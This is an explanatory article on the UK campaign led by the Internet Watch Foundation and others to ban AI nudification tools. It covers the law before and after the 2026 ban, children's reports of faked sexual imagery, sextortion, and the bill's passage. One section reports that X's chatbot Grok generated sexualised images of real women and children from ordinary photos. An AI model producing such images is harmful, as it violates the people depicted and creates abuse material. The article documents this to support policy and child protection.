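# The Internet Watch Foundation's campaign against nudification apps and the UK ban

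## Nudification apps, the Internet Watch Foundation and the law before the ban

Nudification tools, or nudify apps, are apps, websites, bots and AI models that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image of them. On 18 December 2025, the British government promised to ban them in a strategy to halve violence against women and girls (the VAWG strategy), as BBC News reported in *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps* (2025). Parliament wrote the ban into the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and making or supplying such a tool has been a criminal offence since 29 June 2026.

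Several organisations had campaigned for the ban, including the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the office of the Children's Commissioner for England, Dame Rachel de Souza, whose job is to speak for children's rights. The IWF is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and works to have it removed from the internet. CSAM means sexual imagery of anyone under 18 that is illegal in the UK, whether it came from a camera, an editing program or an AI model. The campaigners objected to a fairly narrow gap in the law. By 2025 it already covered much of what people did with nudification tools, but hardly covered the tools themselves.

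### How the tools work

Nudification apps use an AI model trained on many pictures of naked bodies to generate a naked body and fit it to the person in a photo, leaving the face and surroundings unchanged. People call this "undressing" someone, but a photograph of a clothed person holds no record of what is under the clothes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual AI imagery on the forum 4chan, used a separate detector for nudified pictures because they are real photographs with only certain regions of the body replaced.

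The tools' failures also suggest that they generate a body rather than reveal the real one, since software that revealed real bodies would work on anyone. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, describes a 2019 app that could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. The Children's Commissioner cites evidence that many tools still have this limitation.

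Because the body is invented, one clothed picture is enough. The person in it need never have posed nude or sent anyone an intimate photo. Ding and colleagues cite a yearbook portrait and a social media post as typical source images, and say the process takes minutes and no technical skill. Anyone with a photo online is therefore a possible target. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that non-celebrities made up about 56% of the people depicted in the material it examined, and about 60% of those in videos. The material came from a single anonymous forum where users openly request such images, so the share may well differ elsewhere. According to the study, earlier work missed the shift towards ordinary people, partly because images of them circulate less widely and attract less public attention.

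A nudified image causes harm because it shows a real person's face, which anyone who knows them will recognise. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) quotes a girl whose classmates made fake nudes of her when she was 14. She said of the image that "it has the same shame and the same guilt as a real photo".

### How they reach users and earn money

Most dedicated tools are websites or bots inside messaging apps, and users pay for them in credits, according to *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online communities that sustain nudification. Some people use open-source models that others have tuned for the purpose. General-purpose image generators can also produce such images when their safeguards are weak. X's chatbot Grok, for example, produced thousands of sexualised images in late December 2025.

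None of this requires a trip to a hidden corner of the internet. Ding and colleagues collect the evidence:

- The analysis firm Graphika tracked 34 nudification services and counted more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. The services relied on advertising on mainstream social media and on referral links that rewarded customers for bringing in others.
- An audit of Google, Yahoo and Bing found that obvious search terms led to a nudification tool within the first 20 results on all three.
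- The Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make a clothed woman appear naked or barely dressed. Users had downloaded them more than 705 million times, and they had brought in $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.
- The publication Indicator looked at 85 nudification websites. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Indicator put the income of the nudification trade at over $36 million.

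The two money figures measure different things, so they need not conflict. The Tech Transparency Project counted all income from store apps capable of nudifying, though some customers presumably wanted those apps for something else. Indicator tried to estimate the size of the trade in undressing services alone. The download figure has the same weakness as the Tech Transparency Project's income figure. It shows how easily people could get the software, not how many fake nudes were made or how many people made them. The figures do show that nudification was a business with ordinary commercial suppliers. This matters for a ban because a regulator can find the advertisers, hosts and payment companies that such a business uses.

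### The Internet Watch Foundation and Report Remove

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs a hotline. Its analysts assess reports from the public and also search for abuse imagery themselves, which very few hotlines have the authority to do. Technology companies, including AI developers, are members of the IWF, and their fees help fund its work.

It needs legal permission to do any of this. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, explains that English courts have read the offence of "making" an indecent image of a child so broadly that opening an email attachment can count. An analyst without legal protection would commit the offence repeatedly in a normal day's work. A separate agreement between prosecutors and police chiefs, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding*, is meant to reassure people who run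 or manage communications services that they are protected when they handle such images to combat them.

The IWF deals with sexual images of children, so its figures exclude the fake nudes of adult women that nudification tools also produce. It also had no legal remit to test the tools, so when its analysts found abuse images on a chatbot site in 2025, they could not check whether the chatbot had generated them. The government has since moved to let designated bodies test AI models. The IWF has learned most of what it knows about nudification tools from the images they produce, from what offenders write to one another, and from children.

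The children's accounts come through Report Remove, a confidential service that the IWF runs with Childline, the UK helpline for children. Anyone under 18 in the UK who fears that a nude or sexual image of them is circulating can open a Childline account and submit the image or a link to it. IWF analysts assess the image and try to get it taken down if it meets the legal threshold. The service accepts fakes as well as real photographs, and its data on faked imagery became some of the campaign's main evidence.

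### The law on images of children

The law on indecent images of children was already strict in early 2025. The Protection of Children Act 1978, which applies in England and Wales (Scotland has its own statute), makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of anyone under 18, to possess one with a view to distributing or showing it, or to advertise that one distributes or shows them. The Act applies equally to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, whatever their origin. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. Good AI output passes this test, and a successful nudified picture passes almost by definition, since most of it is a photograph.

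Two other statutes cover possession. Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it an offence to possess an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, even with no plan to show it to anyone. Summaries often attribute this offence to the 1978 Act. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers possession of "prohibited images", such as drawings, cartoons and computer graphics that don't look like photographs, provided they are pornographic and obscene. Its chapter on *Images of children* expressly excludes photographs and pseudo-photographs, so this offence would rarely be the right charge for a nudified picture.

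These offences also apply to young users. A pupil who nudifies a classmate can be prosecuted for making a pseudo-photograph if the result is indecent. YJLC's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (“AI-CSAM”)* (2025), a note for lawyers who work with young defendants, confirms this and adds that the usual alternatives to court, such as youth cautions, remain available.

### The law on images of adults

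Adults had much less protection, and it came in stages. The *Online Safety Act 2023* added section 66B to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, making it an offence to share, or threaten to share, a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The offence has been in force in England and Wales since 31 January 2024. The words "appears to show" cover deepfakes, according to the College of Policing's guidance for officers, *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state*.

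Section 66B did not cover someone who made a fake nude of a colleague and kept it. Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* traces this deliberate omission to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales and had recommended against an offence of merely making an intimate image without consent. The Commission reasoned that harm came from publication, or the fear of it, and that an image nobody else saw did not do enough damage to justify a crime. This reasoning is harder to defend once anyone can make a convincing fake in minutes and send it in seconds, because the gap between making and sharing then gives a victim very little protection.

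Parliament changed its approach in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Section 138 added two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, both concerning "purported intimate images". These appear to be photographs or films of a real adult in an intimate state, but are not simply genuine photographs or films of that person.

Section 66E makes it an offence to *create* such an image without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. Editing an existing picture counts as creating one only if the result appears to show a person, or something intimate, that the original did not. The section therefore covers putting a naked body on a photo of a clothed person, but not brightening a nude photo.

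Section 66F covers requesting such an image. The crime is complete even if nobody makes the image, and it doesn't matter where in the world the recipient of the request is. Agreeing to an offer can count as a request, which seems well suited to a market where strangers offer to make these images. Both offences can be tried only in a magistrates' court and currently carry a maximum sentence of six months. A defendant who proves a reasonable excuse has a defence.

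These two offences came into force on 6 February 2026. The Act had received royal assent on 19 June 2025, but ministers had to choose the start date later by regulation, as Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences* noted at the time. They set it in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which a minister signed on 15 January. A justice minister, Baroness Levitt, gave the February date in a written answer of 19 January, reproduced by Parallel Parliament as *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026), and said the delay was to give courts and police time to prepare. *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, published by the law firm Wiggin during the controversy over Grok in January 2026, wrongly said that the offences had come into force the week before, following a statement to the Commons by the Technology Secretary, Liz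 Kendall. That was the week the regulations were signed.

When the government promised in December 2025 to ban the tools, a man who used one on a photo of an adult woman and showed nobody the result still committed neither the sharing offence nor the creation offence.

### A lawful tool for an unlawful picture

The Children's Commissioner put the campaigners' point plainly in a report of April 2025. Creating or sharing a sexually explicit image of a child was illegal, her office said in the press notice *Children’s Commissioner calls for immediate ban of AI apps*, but the technology used to make it remained legal. The image offences were not written for people who build a nudification tool, advertise it and sell credits for it. The advertising offence in the 1978 Act applies to people who advertise that they distribute or show indecent images. At least on its wording, it does not cover advertising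 software that a customer might use to make them.

Prosecutors had one indirect route against suppliers, the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to encourage or assist someone else's crime. The Crown Prosecution Service lists this offence among the possible charges in cases about images of children. But it depends on what the supplier intended or believed about the customer's crime. A supplier who markets a tool for use on adults, and never asks whose photo the customer has, can deny intending or expecting anything illegal. Until February 2026, if the photo showed an adult and the customer kept the result private, the customer had committed no image offence for the supplier to assist.

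Besides a ban, De Souza asked for three other measures, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025): a legal duty on developers of generative AI to screen their products for nudifying risks to children and reduce those risks, an effective way for children to get explicit deepfakes of themselves removed, and official recognition that this abuse is part of the problem of girls' safety online. She thought the ban itself needed little debate because there was no good reason for a tool that makes naked images of children to exist. The Internet Watch Foundation makes the broader claim that nudification tools have "no positive use case".

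The broader claim is harder to turn into law. A child cannot consent to a sexual image, so a tool for making sexual images of children has no lawful users. But an adult can consent to a fake nude, and sections 66E and 66F depend on whether she did. A court can only judge consent to a particular image, which does not exist until someone uses the software. A ban on tools therefore needs another way to distinguish a guilty supplier from the maker of a general image editor.

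The Revenge Porn Helpline, part of the charity SWGfL, welcomed the creating and requesting offences, which criminalised users, but warned that gaps would remain, particularly around nudification apps and tools. On 11 May 2026, in a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government stated that AI models optimised to produce CSAM, often in the likeness of real children, were also "not currently illegal in the UK".

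## The evidence on use by and against young people

Nobody knows how many fake nudes of British children exist, or how many people have made one. Campaigners and ministers relied instead on children's reports to Report Remove, surveys of teenagers, counts of AI-generated abuse images and estimates of traffic to nudification tools. Most of this evidence covers more than nudification, and some of it concerns adult offenders rather than classmates.

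### Reports from children

Since 2025, children using Report Remove have been able to say whether they believe their imagery is fake. On 18 December 2025, the day the government promised the ban, the IWF published figures from their answers. According to the IWF's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025), analysts confirmed between January and September that the imagery in 846 reports met the legal threshold for CSAM. In 161 of those reports (19%), the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake.

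The IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* gives the totals for all of 2025, and its *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives the later counts of faked imagery.

| Period | All reports received | Received, with faked imagery | All actioned reports | Actioned, with faked imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | not given | not given | 846 | 161 (19%) |
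| All of 2025 | 1,894 | 397 (21%) | 1,175 | 221 (19%) |
| January to June 2026 | not given | 420 | not given | 268 |

Report Remove received 420 reports involving faked imagery in the first half of 2026, slightly more than double the 2025 average of about 199 per half-year. Actioned reports rose faster, from an average of about 18 a month between January and September 2025 to 20 a month in the last quarter and 45 a month in the first half of 2026. Almost all of this growth came before the ban took effect on 29 June 2026, so these figures can't show whether the ban has worked.

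It is less clear that fakes make up a growing share of what children report. The share hardly changed during 2025, from 19% of actioned reports in the first nine months to 18% in the last three. For 2026 the IWF gave the number of reports with faked imagery but not the total, so the share cannot be calculated. If the share had stayed at 21%, Report Remove would have received about 2,000 reports in six months, more than in the whole of 2025.

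Reports of every kind may well have increased. Reports of sextortion, which is blackmail with a threat to spread someone's nude or sexual images, also passed their 2025 total within the first half of 2026, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. If all reports to the service grew that fast, the increase in faked imagery could mostly reflect that overall growth. The IWF described suspected fakes as an "increasingly prominent feature" of its cases, which may be right, but confirming it would require the missing total for all reports.

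More reports don't necessarily mean more abuse either. Report Remove received 1,142 reports in 2024 and 1,894 in 2025, a rise of 66%, according to the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). Over that time the IWF was working with police forces and the children's charity NSPCC, which runs Childline, to tell more children about the service, and it thinks this probably contributed to the increase. When its awareness campaign won two awards, the IWF cited a 77% rise in young people's reports in *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards*. A rise in reports can't easily measure both a campaign's success and the amount of abuse.

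### What counts as faked

The child decides whether to call an image fake, while analysts decide only whether it is illegal. A child is well placed to know whether they ever posed for a picture, but often can't know how somebody else made it. The category is therefore broad, covering AI, nudification tools, computer-generated imagery and other kinds of image editing, such as using ordinary software to paste a girl's face onto a pornographic photo.

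Blackmailers also edit real pictures. The IWF describes collages that combine a boy's nude photo with a picture of his face, his contact list and a written accusation that he is a sex offender. Some boys might reasonably report such a collage as manipulated, even though the nude photo in it is real. The IWF has not said how often this happens.

The 19% is a share of reports, and one child can make several. A report can contain up to 50 images or videos and is counted as faked if the child believes any of them is fake, so the share of images that are fake could be much lower. IWF analysts still describe the images and videos that children submit as "almost always self-generated", meaning that the child took them.

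The UK Government dropped most of these qualifications in *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy*, the press release that announced the ban. It said that 19% of reporters had stated that their imagery "had been manipulated in some way using AI". The IWF said on the same day that the manipulation "could include the use of AI, nudifying apps or photo editing software". AI may well account for most of it, given how little effort the tools require, but the children's answers don't establish that or distinguish nudification tools from other kinds of AI.

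Hundreds of children in the UK asked for help in 2025 with sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, and analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 56% of their reports. In the first half of 2026, analysts confirmed it in 64% of such reports. The illegal images were not necessarily the fake ones, since a report can contain both real and altered pictures.

### Surveys and interviews

Report Remove receives reports only from children who know about it and are willing to ask for help. Surveys can reach other children, but their questions usually cover something broader than being the victim of a nudification tool.

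Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, found in 2024 that 13% of teenagers had some experience of nude deepfakes. This included coming across one online or knowing someone who had used a nudification tool, so most of that 13% may not have been victims. The survey is now useful mainly for showing how familiar teenagers already were with such images more than a year before the government promised a ban.

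The Children's Commissioner for England's April 2025 report drew on conversations with children. Girls told her team that they kept pictures of themselves off the internet in case somebody nudified them. These interviews can't establish how many girls do this, but they reveal a harm that Report Remove and the police would never record, because a girl who stops posting has no image to report and may never become a victim.

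A 2026 survey by the UK Safer Internet Centre came closest to measuring what happens among classmates. It found that 12% of 13 to 17-year-olds had seen people their own age use AI to make sexual images of others. This suggests that the practice was familiar in many schools, but the share of pupils who had made such images or appeared in them could be far below 12%. If one pupil makes a fake of another and shows it to a group of 20, all 20 could truthfully answer yes. Some pupils may also have counted an image they had only heard about.

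The largest estimate comes from research in 11 countries, which did not include the UK. Reuters (2026), in *UNICEF calls for criminalisation of AI content depicting child sex abuse*, reported UNICEF's estimate that over 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. UNICEF produced it with the child protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL. The number must be a projection from a much smaller sample. Few children in such a sample would report being victims, so a small error in that count becomes a large one when researchers scale it up to whole populations. The estimate is good evidence that the problem is international, but a poor guide to how common deepfakes of this kind are in British schools.

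### The government's figures on scale

The UK Government also supported the pledge with two older figures, without naming a source for either. It said that 24 million people worldwide had visited nudification services in September 2023, and that research had found 276,149 sexual deepfakes on a single dedicated site that year, 96% of them depicting women.

The figure of 24 million matches Graphika's count of unique visitors to 34 services. Someone who tried three services may be counted three times. The count also covers adults and children in every country, and includes people who visited a site without making anything. It was more than two years old when ministers used it.

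The origin of the 276,149 is harder to establish. Even if it is accurate, it describes the contents of one site that specialised in sexual deepfakes. Such sites also carry videos in which someone has put a celebrity's face on a pornographic performer, which is a different technique from undressing a photo. The figure also does not show how many of the people depicted were under 18.

None of the newer measurements is a direct update of an older one. In July 2025 Indicator estimated that the 85 websites it examined together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. This is lower than Graphika's total for fewer services, but the two lists of sites differ, so the lower figure does not show that demand fell. The Tech Transparency Project's count of app downloads is also newer, but neither it nor the traffic data measures how many British teenagers used such a tool.

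### Classmates and adult offenders

Nudification tools cause different problems when used in schools than when used by organised criminals, and the evidence on each comes from different sources.

The evidence on use by classmates consists mostly of surveys and individual cases. In a press release, the UK Government cited Almendralejo, a town in Spain where several perpetrators used nudification apps to make fake nudes of 20 children, but it did not mention that the perpetrators were also local children. The case shows that a few pupils can harm a whole year group without buying specialist equipment or having criminal contacts. It also complicates the idea of a crackdown on predators, since many of those who use the tools against children are children too.

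There is more data on adult offending, much of it from the IWF's hotline. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 4,586 AI-generated images of realistic child sexual abuse, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images they recorded (IWF, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*). They also found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before. The growth continued in the first half of 2026, when the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

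These counts are probably a poor guide to what happens in schools. The most common age group in the AI-generated images of 2025 was 7 to 10, at 44%, whereas the main users of Report Remove are between 14 and 17. The IWF suggests that younger children may be easier for image generators to depict, and notes that some creators produce large sets of pictures of the same child. If a pupil makes a fake on a phone and shows it to friends in a private chat, the IWF's analysts would normally never see it unless the victim used Report Remove. The totals also combine nudified photos with AI scenes generated from written descriptions. The IWF (2026) warns in its annual report that its findings do not measure global prevalence.

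Adult offenders also use ordinary photos of schoolchildren. In July 2026 the National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's work against organised crime, described a gang that took pictures of pupils from a British school's website and used AI to turn them into more than 100 sexual images. The gang then tried to blackmail the school, and needed no contact with the pupils to do so. The IWF acted to stop people from uploading the images, and joined the agency in advising parents to reconsider which pictures of their children they made public.

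### Sextortion

Most sextortion that reaches the IWF begins with a real picture. Boys typically believe they are exchanging nudes with someone about their own age, and once they have sent one, the blackmailer demands money. A blackmailer with a nudification tool doesn't need the victim to send a nude.

In 2024 the IWF found an offender's guide that encouraged others to use nudification tools to blackmail children. Girls have also reported threats to share nude images of them that they say are fake. These accounts show that the method is in use, but not how often. The IWF's material on 2025 is slightly inconsistent about this kind of extortion. In its analysis of Report Remove, the IWF says that AI has made sextortion worse and that offenders can now make fake imagery of young people who have shared nothing sexual. In its chapter on AI-generated imagery, it treats extortion with such images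 more as a worry about what gangs may do once they understand the technology.

Sextortion as a whole has certainly become more visible. The IWF's *Child sexual extortion cases in the UK soar* (2025) counted 153 confirmed reports in the first half of 2025, up from 89 a year earlier. By the end of 2025 there had been 394 through Report Remove, or 34% of its actioned reports, compared with 23% in 2024. Since the first half of 2026 alone exceeded that total, reports were arriving at more than two and a half times the rate of a year before. (The IWF's 2025 total for sextortion from all sources was 397, which happens to be the same as the number of Report Remove reports involving faked imagery. They are separate counts.)

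The IWF tags a report as sextortion only if the child mentions it or the imagery makes it evident, so the real number is probably higher. It has not published how many sextortion reports also involved faked imagery. Without that figure, the growth in sextortion can't be used to measure harm from nudification tools. Much of the growth would presumably have happened without the tools.

### Girls and boys

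The evidence on sex points in opposite directions depending on whether one looks at AI-generated abuse images or at children asking for help.

| What the IWF counted | Period | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated abuse imagery, where analysts recorded sex | 2024 | 98% | |
| AI-generated abuse images | 2025 | 97% | |
| Abuse images not made with AI | 2025 | 77% | |
| Images actioned through Report Remove | 2025 | 21% | 79% |
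| Sextortion reports to Report Remove | 2025 | | 98% |
| Sextortion reports to Report Remove | 2026 | | 95% |

The figures are compatible because they count different things. The first three rows show whom offenders depict in the material analysts find. Girls are the majority in that material with or without AI, but AI makes the imbalance much greater. The other rows show who comes forward, and boys who face an immediate demand for money have an urgent reason to do so. In Newswav's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals*, the IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, called the contrast stark and said it was difficult to explain exactly why boys made up most sextortion cases.

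Girls who face sextortion may also be less likely to appear in the data. The IWF's *Sexually Coerced Extortion* describes offenders who demand more explicit material from older teenage girls instead of money, and then share or sell it. Australian research from 2025, reported in the Albany Advertiser's *Big tech failing to detect sextortion with Australian cases continuing to rise*, found that among 16 to 18-year-olds, blackmailers were far more likely to ask boys for money and more likely to ask girls for further images. A girl asked for images might not recognise this as the blackmail that awareness campaigns describe.

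The government placed the nudification ban in its strategy on violence against women and girls. The evidence on AI-generated imagery supports that choice, as does the history of the tools, some of which could not produce images of men at all. The Report Remove figures on faked imagery, which ministers quoted in the same announcement, are much weaker support because the IWF did not break them down by sex. If boys submitted the same share of the fakes as of all images, most of the children behind the 19% were boys.

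A ban on nudification tools targets images made without the victim's participation, and girls appear to be the main victims of those. It would do little to help a boy whom a blackmailer has tricked into sending a real photo. The strategy's proposed software for blocking nudity on children's phones is much more relevant to him, but having it on a girl's phone would not stop a classmate from nudifying her school photo on another device.

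## From the pledge to the Act, 2025 to April 2026

### Who asked for a ban

The IWF called for a ban on nudification tools only after others had done so. In May 2024 it briefed MPs on the Criminal Justice Bill, an earlier bill that would have made it an offence to create sexual deepfakes of adults. In that briefing, *Criminal Justice Bill Report Stage* (2024), the IWF supported the offence and welcomed the removal of several nudification apps from Apple's and Google's stores. Two prominent websites, with up to 550,000 British users a month between them, had also become unavailable in the UK. The IWF told MPs that this would protect children too, because children often used such apps to make indecent images of each other. But it did not ask MPs to support a ban on the apps.

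Internet Matters called for a ban on nudification apps in October 2024, arguing that the law was not keeping pace with the technology, the County Press reported. The next call came from Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led a review of online pornography for the government and published it on 27 February 2025. The review's 32 recommendations included a ban on nudification apps, according to the charity CARE (2025). The government was asked in March what it would do about the review and replied that it was still assessing the findings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Pornography Review* (2025).

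The government's Crime and Policing Bill, then before the Commons, already included a narrower measure, the CSA image-generator offence, aimed at AI tools made to produce child sexual abuse material. The IWF's chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, welcomed the offence when he gave evidence to MPs on 27 March. According to the IWF's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025), he told them that analysts had found dozens of AI models trained on real victims.

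The government relied on this planned offence when the Children's Commissioner, Dame Rachel de Souza, demanded an immediate ban on nudification apps in April. The BBC's *Call for ban on AI apps creating naked images of children* reports that a spokesperson replied that child sexual abuse material was already illegal and that further offences would cover AI tools designed to create it. This met her demand only in part, since suppliers could still say they had designed their apps for pictures of adults.

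Pressure also came from the governing party. A Labour supporter who had campaigned for age checks on pornography sites argued for a ban in *Nudification apps facilitate digital sexual assault* (LabourList, 2025), noting that social media sites were showing young people advertisements for the apps. The article reported that 84% of teenagers and 80% of parents supported a ban. The Labour MP Jess Asato tabled amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill in 2025 and later thanked ministers for accepting the principle behind them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Jess Asato* (2026).

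It is harder to say when the IWF first called for a ban. On the day of the government's pledge, it referred to "months of campaigning by the IWF and others" but gave no starting date. In August 2025 it had publicised a letter from ten children's rights groups urging the Home Secretary to address the sexual abuse of girls in the coming VAWG strategy. By October the government had confirmed that the strategy would cover child sexual abuse. The IWF's *UK policy work* lists nudify apps as one item in a broader demand to criminalise AI-generated abuse imagery.

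The IWF argued for a ban because nudification apps made it too easy to produce a fake nude of a real child, and its analysts were finding such images in collections of abuse imagery. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said the apps "have no reason to exist as a product". If they have no benefits to weigh against that harm, there is little reason to wait for each user to commit a crime before acting. The argument applies less clearly to software with other uses, and this soon became a problem in the House of Lords.

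### The December pledge

On 9 December 2025, peers debated Baroness Bertin's Amendment 298 during committee stage, the Lords' detailed examination of the Bill. The amendment was aimed at users and would have made it a crime to possess nudification software, though the Children's Commissioner urged peers to support it as an outright ban. Peers from several parties backed it, including the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records him citing an IWF finding that AI-generated child exploitation imagery had increased by 380% between 2023 and 2024, a figure that covered far more than nudified photos.

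The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, sympathised with the amendment's aim but opposed it. Parallel Parliament's *All 20 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26* records her reasons. She said the amendment would not reach the people who supplied the tools, and as drafted it would criminalise possession of legitimate software that creates intimate images, such as medical tools. The first objection was stronger, since a possession offence alone would have left the sellers in business. The second was a drafting problem that an exemption could fix. Levitt promised an update before the Bill's next stage in the Lords, and several peers complained that the government was using reviews to put off decisions.

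Nine days later, on 18 December, the government promised a ban in its violence against women and girls strategy. The new offence would cover creating and supplying nudification tools, and police would be able to pursue companies and individuals. In the announcement, the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, went slightly further, promising that people who profited from the tools or enabled their use would "feel the full force of the law". Taken literally, that could include app stores, advertisers and payment companies, although the rest of the announcement mentioned only people who design and supply the tools.

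The strategy also aimed to make it impossible for children in the UK to take, share or view nude images on their phones. The government first planned to do this by working with technology companies, while the IWF and the Children's Commissioner wanted compulsory protections. After talks with Apple and Google that began on 8 June 2026, ministers decided that the companies' commitments fell short. On 9 September they announced legislation to require nudity filters that are on by default and that only a verified adult can turn off, according to DCMS's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026).

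SWGfL, the charity behind the Revenge Porn Helpline, supported the ban but thought the government's strategy neglected adult women. SWGfL's *Violence Against Women and Girls Strategy* counted ten mentions of children for every mention of adults in the strategy, and seven to one in the accompanying action plan. The counts are crude, particularly because the strategy often calls adults "women", "victims" or "survivors", as SWGfL noted. Its more substantial complaint was that the government had rejected a proposal from another Conservative peer, Baroness Owen, for a register of intimate images shared without consent. Platforms could have used the register to block copies of an image, so victims would not have to report it to one site after another.

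De Souza had almost the opposite concern, that too much of the strategy would protect only girls aged 16 or over. Both criticisms could be fair, since a strategy can have detailed plans for schools and children's services and still leave out younger girls elsewhere.

### Grok

Within weeks of the pledge, the best-known nudification tool in Britain was Grok, which nobody had sold as a nudification app. Users of X found that it would undress people in ordinary photos, and the Irish Examiner's *Nudification apps have no legitimate reason to exist, says online reporting platform* reported that users could make sexualised images from photographs of real women and children.

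The IWF said its analysts had found sexual images of girls on a dark web forum, where users claimed to have made them with Grok. The analysts could judge whether the images were illegal but could not verify which tool had made them, so the images were weaker evidence about Grok than the pictures it posted publicly on X.

X first limited the function to paying subscribers and, after further condemnation, said it had disabled the ability to undress real people. Its owner, Elon Musk, called the official response an attack on free speech. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an urgent investigation. On 12 January 2026 Kendall told the Commons that the government would bring into force the offence of creating intimate images without consent, and repeated the promise to ban nudification apps. She also announced that creating and requesting such images would become priority offences under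 the Online Safety Act, which means platforms must take steps to prevent users from encountering the illegal content.

Ministers had promised the ban before the outcry over Grok, but the episode probably sped up the creation offence, which had been without a start date since the previous June. It also exposed a weakness in campaigning against "apps", because removing every dedicated nudification app from sale would not have stopped a general-purpose chatbot from doing the same thing.

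Giles Herdale, writing for the technology trade body techUK, was more concerned about enforcement. In *Grok, nudification and addressing online harms to women and girls*, Herdale (2026) pointed out that the only policing commitment in the strategy's plans for online abuse was to use more undercover officers. On this view, new offences do little for victims if most police forces still treat digital investigation as a specialist matter.

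### "No to Nudify"

On 10 February 2026 the IWF and six other organisations called for a worldwide ban. INHOPE's *Unifying Voices Worldwide* (2026) lists the other six as Child Helpline International, Safe Online, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the Dutch organisation Offlimits, WeProtect Global Alliance and INHOPE, an association of hotlines like the IWF's. In total, 107 organisations, institutions and individual experts endorsed the statement, including these seven, INTERPOL, the NSPCC and the City of Amsterdam.

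The signatories gave governments two years to act. They called on every country to outlaw developing, distributing, possessing and commercially using nudification tools, and to require app stores, hosting companies and internet providers to block access to them (full text in Offlimits' *Unifying Voices Worldwide*, 2026). They also wanted safeguards so that the law would not criminalise children, and exemptions for "legitimate use". The exemptions fit awkwardly with their claim that the technology "serves no good purpose", and suggest that they had run into the same drafting problem as Levitt.

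The IWF and its partners sought a global ban because companies build, distribute and profit from the tools across borders. In *CSA partners from around the world join forces* (2026), the IWF argued that tools that remain legal and accessible anywhere will go on harming children everywhere. This is a good reason not to rely on British law alone, because a website run from abroad can serve British users while its owners stay out of reach of British police. But a country can order companies at home to block a foreign site, so a national ban need not wait for every other government. Even universal bans would not remove open-source models that people have already downloaded.

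The IWF wanted the European Commission to classify nudification apps as a prohibited practice under the EU's AI Act, and to use its powers over large platforms to restrict the apps. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. It also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but did not ban the software. Britain's Crime and Policing Act bans the tools and also contains a 48-hour removal duty.

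### The Bill's last stages

The government tabled its ban on 23 February 2026, as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Two ministers explained it to the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). The new clause applied to people and companies that made or supplied nudification tools, and set a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Users remained covered by the existing offences on images.

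Bertin still wanted a possession offence, and on 2 March she put to a vote a version revised to address Levitt's concern about medical tools. According to the text in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), one part covered software whose "primary purpose" was to create or alter intimate images, and another covered any software that a person kept with the intention of making them. Both allowed a defence of reasonable excuse. Only adults could commit the offence, so a pupil would not have become a criminal merely for having an app on their phone.

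Peers added a possession offence to the Bill, but on 14 April the government asked MPs to remove it. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones told the Commons that the other measures already amounted to "an effective ban". She said a possession offence would make no meaningful difference, partly because people used many of the tools online without possessing them (Parallel Parliament).

Her argument is persuasive for websites and messaging bots, where the user has only an account. It is much weaker for open-source models, which people can download and keep running on their own computers after the supplier is closed down. A possession offence would have given police a reason to act before someone with such a model made an image, although they might rarely have known that the person had it.

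Jones's "effective ban" also relied on another government amendment, which gave ministers the power to bring chatbots such as Grok fully under the Online Safety Act. The Conservative MP Dame Caroline Dinenage objected that this focused on removing illegal content rather than requiring companies to design safe products. She compared it to waiting for a plane to crash before thinking about its safety features. Jones agreed that companies should design out such risks but preferred regulation to criminal law, because regulation could reach companies overseas. The government promised to report on its progress with the chatbot rules by the end of the year.

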